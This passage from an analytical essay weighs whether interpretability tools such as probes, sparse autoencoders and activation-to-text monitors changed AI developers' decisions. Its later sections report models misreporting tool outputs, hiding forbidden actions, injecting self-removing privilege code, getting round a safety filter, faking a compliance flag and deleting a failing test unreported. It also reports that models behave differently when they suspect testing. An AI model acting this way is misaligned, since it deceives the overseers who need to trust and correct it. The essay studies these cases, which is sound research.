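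The explanations also pointed to a translation error. Mismatched pairs could come from bilingual users, language lessons, or a bug that attached replies to the wrong prompts, but the phrase "likely translated from Russian" fits a translation error better than any of these. However, a search for mismatched pairs would have turned up the examples whichever cause the engineer suspected.

A plain search of the data would probably have found the cause. The NLA may have led someone to run that search sooner, which is useful when a release is close. The best evidence that the explanations made a difference would be an earlier search that had failed, but Anthropic hasn't published whether there was one.

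### Misreported tool calls

The other case began with Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, in which one model puts another through many invented situations and looks for bad behaviour. The audits showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one example, it reported 491 when the tool had been rigged to return 492. The system prompt in that example described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also instructed the model to report results accurately.

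Anthropic's two accounts agree that behavioural testing came first. They differ on what happened next:

| | System card, February 2026 | NLA paper, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what noticed the behaviour | Automated behavioural audit | Automated behavioural audit |
| What raised a hypothesis | SAE features for bugs and deception, which suggested an intent to deceive | NLA text, which suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance |
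| What tested it | An attribution graph, which pointed to the answer worked out in advance | An attribution graph, which supported the NLA's account |
| What the text explanations added | Signs that the model associated its answer with deception afterwards | The original hypothesis, and signs that the model registered the discrepancy |
| Action in response | None recorded | None recorded |

The February account was written closer to the events. The May paper introduces NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the case to recommend a workflow in which NLAs suggest hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods test them. Both accounts could be accurate if several people were studying the same transcript with different tools. But if the card describes the events in order, the attribution graph had already explained where the answer came from, and the NLA provided supporting evidence.

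The deception features had raised the possibility that the model was misleading the user on purpose. The attribution graph made this less likely for the answer itself. After the answer, however, features for deception and mistakes became active, and at the next token the text explanation described a deceptive response. Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, and one result was "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Its researchers concluded that the model hadn't inserted the answer in order to deceive, but had then recognised that it was misleading.

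If the graph had shown a plan to deceive, Anthropic would presumably have investigated further. The analysis was therefore plausibly a check that could have affected a decision, and its result was fairly clean. However, Anthropic doesn't identify a decision that depended on it. Its summary of the released model's behaviour still describes falsified tool results as "locally deceptive", despite the more benign explanation. On the public evidence, the internal work explained a known problem, and its effect on what Anthropic did is unknown.

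### Grading the evidence for influence

The evidence that a finding influenced a decision can be strong or weak. The grades below measure the strength of that evidence, not whether the finding is true.

| Grade | What the public has | Language switching and tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement that the developer ran the analysis | Available for both |
| 2 | A statement that the finding led to something | NLA text led to the discovery of malformed data; SAE features led to an investigation of intent |
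| 3 | A named decision about the model and the action that followed | Not available for either |
| 4 | A dated record that someone made at the time | Not available for either |
| 5 | Confirmation by an outsider who has seen the dated record | Not available for either |

A grade 1 statement shows that influence was possible. "It led us to" is better evidence because the people who did the work are making a causal claim, though they may still be wrong. Researchers looking back on a successful investigation tend to remember the clue that worked and forget the other ideas they considered. The two accounts of the tool-call case are only three months apart, yet they differ on where the first hypothesis came from.

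At grade 3, the developer names something it changed. The changes to Claude Code would qualify, although reports and tests of the model's behaviour prompted them. Naming a change doesn't establish that the finding led to it, since the company might already have been planning it. Dated notes, tickets or code changes can show whether the plan came before the finding. Ideally, they would also show what else people had tried.

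An outsider who checks those records should ask for the whole log, including the findings that led to no change. A developer that runs hundreds of analyses will have some that come shortly before a fix by chance, and those would look impressive if shown alone.

The card contains something close to a grade 5 record, but it concerns behaviour, not activations. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, received snapshots of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January. Its testers found that the model often said it suspected it was being tested. They decided they couldn't learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo co-wrote and endorsed the summary Anthropic published, so readers get the dates, the observation, the decision and the reason from the people who made the decision.

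The amount of evidence needed depends on how the claim will be used. An auditor deciding whether to try an NLA can reasonably act on a grade 2 story, because trying one on a few transcripts takes little effort. Outside reviewers of a risk report should ask for more evidence if the developer's argument depends on interpretability having caught problems before.

### A record for each finding

A developer could publish most of this information in a dozen lines, and Anthropic already has suitable places for it. It publishes system cards with its models and risk reports every three to six months, and it is trying to supplement these with more frequent standalone reports on model behaviour, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic left the names of affected organisations out of that report to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.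 A developer could similarly omit sensitive details from a record and still give the dates.

For language switching, the public documents fill in about half of the form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Early versions of Opus 4.6 represented a supposed native language of the user long before replying in it |
| Behaviour first noticed | In early versions; outside customers were among those who reported it; date unpublished |
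| Internal analysis | Before the February 2026 system card; exact date unpublished |
| Source of the hypothesis | NLA explanations, under the name "activation oracle" in the card |
| Supporting evidence | An SAE feature for Russia, five transcripts, the "champagne" prompt, and matching training data |
| Other methods tried first | Unpublished |
| Decision about the model, who took it and when | Unpublished |
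| Action | Researchers found malformed training data, date unpublished; no public record of removal or retraining |
| Test of the result | No published comparison with and without the data |
| Finding published | Activation analysis in February 2026; training-data explanation on 7 May 2026 |
| Outside check of the dates | None on the public record |
| Grade of evidence | 2 for finding the data; no evidence for a change to the model |

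## Probes and monitors in regular use at AI developers

There is no public record that Anthropic changed its model in response to the language switching or the misreported tool calls. The effect of internal evidence on decisions is easier to judge in safeguards that read activations while a model is in use, because the developer decides in advance what happens at each score. If a probe's score on a request passes a threshold, the software stops the reply or sends the request to a second check. The score therefore routinely affects how requests are handled, and an engineer can confirm this by switching the probe off and seeing which outcomes change.

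The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect concerning behaviour and trigger automated safeguards or human review. None of this requires access to activations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour during training and using them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It doesn't mention activation-based tools, although OpenAI may have some. When a developer mentions a "monitor", it could be a tool that reads activations or another language model that reads text, so it is worth checking which.

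### How a probe reaches a decision

A linear probe turns an activation into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation at one token, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (0.8, 0, 0.4), with weights (2, −1, 1) and b = −1. The sum is 1.6 + 0 + 0.4 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The probe would flag this token at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

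Developers combine a probe's scores from many tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic probe that keeps a running average of its scores as the model writes. They trained it on conversations with a single label each, harmful or not. But a harmful conversation can open innocently, and the probe has to score the opening before the rest is written. They therefore gave most weight in training to the stretches that the probe scored highest. This meant the probe was penalized very little for scoring an innocent opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

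The probe requires little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already produced to write its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate text classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

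A developer can run a probe on every request and keep a slower check for the doubtful cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two thresholds. Requests below the lower one go through, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. Anthropic's system has one threshold. If an exchange scores above it, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In both designs a low probe score is enough to let a request through, but only Google's can count a request as an attack on the probe score alone.

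### What Google has deployed

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and they thank the Google team that deployed the probes. This is grade 3 evidence on the scale used above for language switching, because the people involved name a change and connect it to the research. The reported error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the live probes flag a request or what happens after they do.

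The experiments concern prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. The researchers compared probes with language models that they had prompted to do the same job:

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack prompts missed | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
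| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 2.21% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 3.71% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 6.18% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. In these results it beats only Flash Lite, so "comparable", the paper's word elsewhere, is fairer than the claim in one caption that the probes perform better than language models. The probe was less likely than Flash to flag harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, but more than twice as likely to flag ordinary coding prompts. Sending the most doubtful 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

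### What Anthropic has tested on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues describe their system as guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a "shadow deployment" between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. A system in shadow deployment normally scores real requests without affecting what users see, so these figures are good evidence about false alarms but weaker evidence that the probe was already stopping replies.

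The paper compares this system with three that read only text:

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest system | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One text classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

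Cunningham and colleagues emphasise a 40-fold compute saving over the single text classifier. Part of that comes from newer models and better engineering, so the eightfold saving over the pair of text classifiers is a better estimate of the probe's contribution. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the pair's compute. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute would cut the overhead from 27.8% to about 6.4%, and reducing the share of traffic that gets a second check from around 10% to 5.5% brings it to 3.5%.

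The probe deserves less credit for sparing innocent users. The paper contrasts its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's earlier text-only system. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. In the newer paper's measurements, two of the text-only systems refused less traffic than the system with the probe. The earlier system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If that figure still held for the oldest system in the table, the version with the probe would add less than 1%.

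Some evidence suggests that probes improve accuracy as well as saving money. On about 7,000 attempts by outside testers to obtain dangerous information, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the small text classifier's were, so the probe and the Haiku classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

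The finished system also had the lowest rate of serious failures under attack, with one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older pair of text classifiers. There were too few failures to establish a real difference between the two, since at the older system's rate, one or two failures would be expected in 198,000 attempts.

### A million requests

Harmful requests are rare, which limits what a developer can sensibly do with a flag. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A probe flags 95% of them and 5.5% of the harmless ones, which is close to the share that Anthropic's probe passed on. A text classifier then checks the flagged requests and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 0.75% of the harmless ones. The prevalence and error rates are invented, but the totals resemble Anthropic's.

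| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | The probe scores them |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 54,995 | The text classifier checks them |
| Confirmed by the classifier | 90 | 410 | The system refuses to answer |
| Answered | 10 | 999,490 | The user gets a reply |

Only one in 580 of the probe's flags is correct. A developer who refused every flagged request would turn away about 55,000 innocent ones, so the reasonable response to a flag is a second automated check. After that check, the system refuses 500 requests, or 0.05% of the total, and 18% of those refusals are correct. That accuracy may be acceptable for refusing requests, since most users can rephrase and try again, but it would be too low for closing accounts without a person reading the conversation first.

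These proportions depend heavily on how many requests are harmful. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 69% of refusals would be correct. A published refusal rate limits how many requests a safeguard can wrongly refuse, but doesn't show what share of its refusals are correct. The classifier's error rates also have to be measured on requests that the probe has already flagged, because a biology student's question that misleads the probe may mislead the classifier too.

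Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by giving the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. When attacks are rare, this is less lenient towards attackers than it looks, because the weights apply to rates rather than counts. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 requests, while ten percentage points of missed attacks is only 10. The weighting treats these as equally bad, so it counts one missed attack as about 1,000 times worse than one false alarm.

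### A filter for personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented case outside the large AI laboratories is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter, deployed in 2025, that looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in users' messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that the company can remove them before further processing. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so the account also advertises its business, but it includes a comparison that doesn't favour its product.

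The filter passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the agent's main model. A classifier then labels each token using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of the smaller model's activations, not the agent's own. Goodfire trained the classifier on invented messages because using real ones would have exposed customers' data. On real messages, it outperformed probes on the raw activations, which surprised the researchers because such probes had done better in most earlier comparisons.

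Goodfire says the probe costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as prompted language models with comparable accuracy. Prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the probe. (F1 combines the share of real items found with the share of flagged items that are real.) But an even smaller text model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task found as many items as the probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted.

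Rakuten's individual filtering decisions depend on activations, but the company could probably have built a text filter that worked about as well without them. Goodfire prefers probes because they are convenient. Once the small model is running, adding a probe for another kind of data requires few additional resources and leaves the existing probes unchanged. A comparison with a text classifier trained for the same job would help show what internal access contributed. Anthropic and Goodfire provide one, while Google's main comparison is with prompted models.

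### Monitors that put activations into words

The Google and Anthropic probes are used to detect misuse by users. Anthropic also wants monitors that can catch misconduct by the model. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are tools of this kind.

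Lindsey argues for improving them because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that describes activations could help and, unlike a probe, doesn't require anyone to choose in advance what to look for.

But a person or an automated system must read each description and decide whether it warrants action, and NLA explanations sometimes contain invented details. Such a monitor can be a useful backup if it catches misconduct that the main checks miss and reviewers have time for its false alarms. Letting a reassuring description cancel another monitor's warning would be unwise. Anthropic's linear probe has a much larger role in the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, where about 94.5% of traffic scores low enough on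 the probe to skip the text classifier.

### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

Of the methods that use a model's internals, developers rely most on probes, which explain very little. A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without anyone knowing how the model represents harm or what it does with that information. Some researchers would call this ordinary machine learning with activations as the input.

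The best argument for that view is that text classifiers work the same way. The fine-tuned model in the Rakuten comparison ends in a linear layer that scores the model's own activations, just as a probe does. If applying learned weights to activations counts as interpretability, then most modern text classifiers qualify too. A misuse probe's flag also describes the user's request, and the model serves mainly as an instrument for measuring it.

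Engineers who don't know what a probe responds to also can't predict how it will behave on unfamiliar traffic. Kramár and colleagues tried several designs, one of which flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary coding requests that came with very long documents. Testing revealed this problem, but tests only cover traffic that someone thought to include.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the best case on the other side in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems, using measurable tasks to check progress. Their approach openly includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a model's internal mechanisms. By this standard, a working monitor that uses little compute is a success for the field even if researchers don't understand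 its weights.

A successful probe also reveals something about the model's internals. At Rakuten, the gap between 51% and 96% showed that Llama's activations contained information about personal data that prompting had failed to bring out. This discovery is modest, and Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also bring out such information.

Researchers can also investigate what a probe has found. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies models that score well on a task without doing what its makers wanted. The researchers compared simple invented code examples to find a direction that accompanies this behaviour, then searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These passages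 make it less likely that the direction only tracks a quirk of the code, but they don't explain how the model comes to cheat. Goodfire proposes using such probes to pause training runs and find faulty tasks, but presents this as a research result rather than a safeguard already in use at a developer.

High accuracy still wouldn't show that researchers had understood the model. In an exchange about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, said that even a perfect breakdown of activations into concepts might not make probes generalise much better. He was replying to the argument that a complete and crisp breakdown should produce better probes on unfamiliar data. If Marks is right, neither the disappointing results of earlier SAE probes nor the good results at Rakuten prove whether the features were correct.

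Deployed probes should count as uses of interpretability findings. Each one relies on the claim that a model's activations differ in a usable way between two kinds of input, and the developer acts on the result. A company can cite a probe's measured error rates in a risk report as evidence that it can limit misuse, but it would need different evidence to argue that it could look inside a model and recognise a plan to deceive.

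## When internal evidence confirms what behavioural tests already showed

In September 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked inside the model for evidence of whether it was hiding something, which a misuse probe's error rate can't show. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, this was the first such audit of a frontier model. Its staff and two outside organisations had already tested the model's behaviour, and several of the internal results matched what they had seen.

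A reader can find out what an internal result adds by first listing what the behavioural tests showed, then comparing each internal result with the list. A result repeats the behavioural evidence if someone could have predicted it from the list. It extends the evidence if it answers a question the list leaves open, such as why the model behaves as it does. It contradicts the evidence if the two can't both be right. Writing the list first helps because, after reading that a "deception" feature was active, it is hard to judge how suspicious the transcript looks on its own.

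### What behaviour had shown about Sonnet 4.5

On the main measure of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 improved by more than 50% over Sonnet 4. But in about 13% of the audit transcripts, it refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute found that it made unprompted remarks about being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

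These remarks about being tested became more common during training, and models that made them rarely went on to do anything harmful. Apollo wrote that it couldn't rule out that awareness of testing partly explained the model's low rate of deception. So the behavioural evidence already showed that awareness was rising and might be making the results look better than they should. It didn't show whether the model suspected tests without saying so, or how it would behave if it didn't suspect them.

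### Features that grew stronger during training

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final one. For several sets of prompts, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all tokens and listed the ten features whose averages had risen most.

Features for fake or fictional content ranked high on the tests of misalignment. "Fake or suspicious content" came first on two of them, a test about sabotaging research and a set of invented honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody will notice. The features barely changed on ordinary documents, and most of the change on random chat questions was related to conversation formatting.

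The internal evidence mostly repeats the behavioural evidence. If a model says more and more often that a scenario looks fake, a feature for fake things will probably become more active too. On most of the tests, the researchers measured the feature's activity on the model's replies as well as the prompts, so the feature could have been responding to the model's own remarks. The honeypot result is more informative because they measured activity only on the prompts.

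The lists also contain many features that don't fit the researchers' conclusion. A feature for colons in a data format rose on three of the four misalignment tests. So did one the researchers had labelled as sexual roleplay, which ranked first on the test about financial crimes. They chose four features for closer study and left out the roleplay feature. It may respond to fiction in general, which would support their conclusion, or it may be irrelevant, like the colon feature. Their choice was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the lists and already knew the model's responses.

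### Amplifying what had changed

The next method compares two models' logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. For each token, the researchers calculated:

amplified score = target + α × (target − previous)

Here "target" is Sonnet 4.5's score, and "previous" is the score from an earlier snapshot or from Sonnet 4. At α = 0 the text comes from Sonnet 4.5, at α = −1 it comes from the older model, and at α = 1 the method exaggerates the changes between them. Suppose the older model has a 1% chance of choosing "test" as the next word and Sonnet 4.5 has a 4% chance. If nothing else had changed, the amplified model would choose it about 15% of the time.

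The amplified model identified honeypots as tests more often, and frequently did so earlier in its reply. Anthropic writes that the comparison "corroborated prior observations", which fairly describes a confirmatory use. The comparison arguably isn't an interpretability finding, since logits are outputs and the method never reads an activation. In one example, the amplified model objected to a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had taken at face value. Anthropic treats such examples as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 can suspect a test without saying so. The hint is weak, because amplifying a tendency to remark on tests will produce more remarks whether or not Sonnet 4.5 suspected anything.

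### Turning awareness down

The inhibition experiment added much more. The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent awareness of testing. Ten were SAE features, including the four they had chosen from the lists. They derived the other four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on the other. They then steered the model away from one direction at a time and repeated the tests.

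On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model took no misaligned actions and said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made these remarks rarer. Inhibiting some of them also led to misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8 or 9%, though for most directions the rate was zero or between 1 and 5%. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same kind of prompt. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model.

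In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, and the model has a chance to delete the evidence first. Without steering, it refused. With one direction inhibited, it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. The original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such actions, so the steering may simply have made it reason less well.

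How much of the improvement over Sonnet 4 awareness could explain depends heavily on the test. On the honeypots, inhibiting the most effective direction reversed roughly three-quarters of the improvement. On 50 prompts about research sabotage, it led to one or a few misaligned actions, compared with a rate of over 40% for Sonnet 4, so awareness might explain about a tenth of the improvement there. On financial crimes, the misalignment rate stayed at zero whichever direction the researchers inhibited. These fractions are rough because steering doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

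Anthropic raises some reasons for caution. The researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that didn't garble the text, and Anthropic says more systematic methods would increase confidence in such experiments. A direction might also combine awareness of testing with good conduct, so that inhibiting it weakens both. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it less likely, because neither the prompts nor the features seem to be about ethics.

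The random-feature control is weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, one of which produced the file deletion. The researchers matched the random features in strength to the chosen SAE features, but not to these four directions, whose strengths varied. Anthropic also stresses that the steered model never did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but a difference between 8 or 9 and 11 cases in 100 could easily be chance. The gap on research sabotage is much clearer.

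The researchers also examined 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier snapshot of the model. Among replies that didn't mention testing, the features only weakly predicted misaligned behaviour. Awareness can therefore affect the model's behaviour without explaining much of the variation between replies.

| Internal result | What behaviour had shown | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake" features rose on prompts and replies | Remarks about testing became more common | Repeats |
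| They also rose on honeypot prompts alone | Nothing about unspoken suspicion | Extends slightly |
| The amplified model objects sooner | Remarks about testing became more common | Repeats |
| Inhibition brings misaligned actions on honeypots | Models rarely misbehaved after such remarks | Extends, by testing the cause |
| Inhibition changes little on research sabotage | No misaligned actions, but a remark every time | Extends |
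| Inhibition changes nothing on financial crimes | No misaligned actions, and remarks only 10% of the time | Mostly repeats |
| No deception features among those that rose | Little sign of deception in tests | Repeats, weakly |

None of the results contradicts the behavioural evidence. The claim that Claude was increasingly aware of being tested could have been made without looking at activations. Estimating how much that awareness affected the test results required them, or at least nobody had produced an estimate by other means. A behavioural team could have made the prompts more realistic, but it would then have been comparing behaviour on different prompts.

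### Whether the Sonnet 4.5 audit changed a decision

Anthropic based its choice of safeguards for the release on automated tests of dangerous capabilities and on comparisons with earlier models. It doesn't mention an internal finding in its account of that decision. Elsewhere it calls for more realistic tests and describes the need as urgent, but mainly because of what the model had said aloud, with the internal work as further support. It had also begun to filter out implausible scenarios from its main audits, and it doesn't credit the internal work for that either. (When it later changed its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, Anthropic attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

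A bad enough result might still have affected the release. If inhibition had raised misaligned actions to 60%, it is hard to imagine the company releasing the model without further work. But it published no threshold in advance, so on the public record the audit was a confirmatory use that also produced a valuable estimate.

Orgad and colleagues are more generous. Their high rating for concreteness and validation comes with a single sentence about a safety audit of Claude, presumably this one. The audit provides good evidence for a finding, with random controls and several sets of prompts, but Orgad and colleagues use "validation" to mean evidence that an action helps. The audit recommended more realistic tests and similar audits of future models, and it didn't test whether either would help.

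The best defence of the high rating is that checking a safety test by steering is itself an action, and Anthropic got a useful answer from it. The company also repeated the check when a bad result could have kept staff from using a model. In February 2026, before letting staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while teams ran about a dozen assessments, including an audit of the model with its awareness of testing suppressed. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

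### Cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

That check missed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners for cyber defence. The behaviour appeared only when staff used the model more widely. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Researchers examined the activations in two such transcripts after the behaviour was discovered.

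In one case, the model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote too broad a search and saw the answer. It then submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error around it, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did this, and the NLA's explanation of the same passage referred to "maintaining plausible deniability". Both findings confirmed what the written reasoning already showed. The absence of worrying features during the original search is more useful, because it supports the view that the search was too broad by accident.

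The other transcript was more ambiguous. The model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file to gain extra privileges, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a comment, it wrote that the removal would keep later comparisons of the files clean. During the removal, however, the NLA text described a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for strategic manipulation were active. This internal evidence extends the behavioural evidence by favouring concealment over the innocent explanation, although the model had also called its own plan "sneaky".

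Anthropic mentions three cover-ups in its summary and concludes from the internal evidence that the model knew its actions were deceptive. Its detailed analysis of what appears to be the third is less clear. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous permissions setting, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the NLA text presented the workaround as legitimate, with the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". In this analysis, Anthropic concludes that the model registered that it was getting round a check but did not necessarily regard this as wrong. The summary leaves out the disagreement between the features and the NLA text.

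A feature's label also isn't enough to tell us how its activity relates to behaviour. When the model was searching for credentials it shouldn't have had, steering it away from an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary means for the task instead. Steering it strongly towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused. So the feature could be active both when the model was inclined to search for credentials and when it held back. Anthropic nevertheless draws a similar conclusion about the later Claude Mythos 5, that it is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

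Some of the internal work on Mythos Preview revealed effects that few people would have guessed from reading the transcripts. Steering an earlier version towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely. The effect seems to work through deliberation, which decreased with the positive emotions and increased with the negative ones.

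### Reasoning about a grader

During training, Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True. An attentive reader could see that this was false and suspect an attempt to fool an automated check. The NLA text matched that suspicion, with the description "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", while the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader. The internal evidence therefore adds a possible account of the model's unspoken reasoning, but Anthropic didn't test whether that reasoning affected what the model wrote.

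In a second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. The NLA text referred to grading at about 10% of tokens. SAE features suggested that the model was aware of breaking a rule, but not that it was aware of a grader. Anthropic trusts the NLA here and suspects that the SAE was too limited to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but the task's instructions had told the model that most of its reward would come from passing the tests, so the NLA text might refer to grading simply because the prompt did.

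Some causal evidence comes from a much simpler test of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked it for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA explanations to describe a penalty and turned the edit into a steering direction. Steering with it produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The result depended on details of the prompt, and it apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service. The experiment shows that an NLA explanation can capture something that affects behaviour, but not that the explanation of the macro script did.

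A less dramatic part of the Mythos Preview work is arguably more relevant to decisions. Anthropic sampled transcripts throughout the later stages of training and flagged those in which a feature of concern was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, the model emptied some files it was supposed to delete, because the training environment had mistakenly left out the deletion tool. A feature for guilt became active as the model planned this workaround. As in the monitoring of Opus 4.6's training, the internal signal came before the behavioural evidence. Anthropic says it sometimes mitigated training problems found in this way, but doesn't say which.

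### Measuring suspicion that the model doesn't voice

Anthropic has also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test without saying so. It reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in addition to the 16% on the destructive coding test and under 1% in real conversations. The model voiced no suspicion on the destructive coding test, so the 16%, if accurate, would extend the behavioural evidence.

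Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript. Another model then judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation, and a single positive was enough to mark the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time. Because one positive in 50 is enough, the result is very sensitive to occasional mistakes. Assuming the 50 judgements were independent, 16% of transcripts would be marked as aware if only 0.35% of explanations mentioned an evaluation, and 26% would be if 0.6% did.

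Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- They compared tests with real use. In 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, the NLA flagged two, or 4%, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model had never mentioned being tested.
- They steered the model towards and away from awareness on six tests. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all of them.
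- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were within the noise.

Together, these checks make it likely that the measure tracks something real, though each has a weakness. The 4% noise estimate is shaky because two flags in 50 sessions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Steering adds a direction to the activations that the NLA then reads, which shows that the NLA can detect it but not that the same thing happens without steering. Some explanations named SWE-bench outright, and the NLA might recognise a famous benchmark itself because it started as a copy of the same model. The researchers think this kind of inference is less likely because the NLA receives one activation at a time instead of the whole text.

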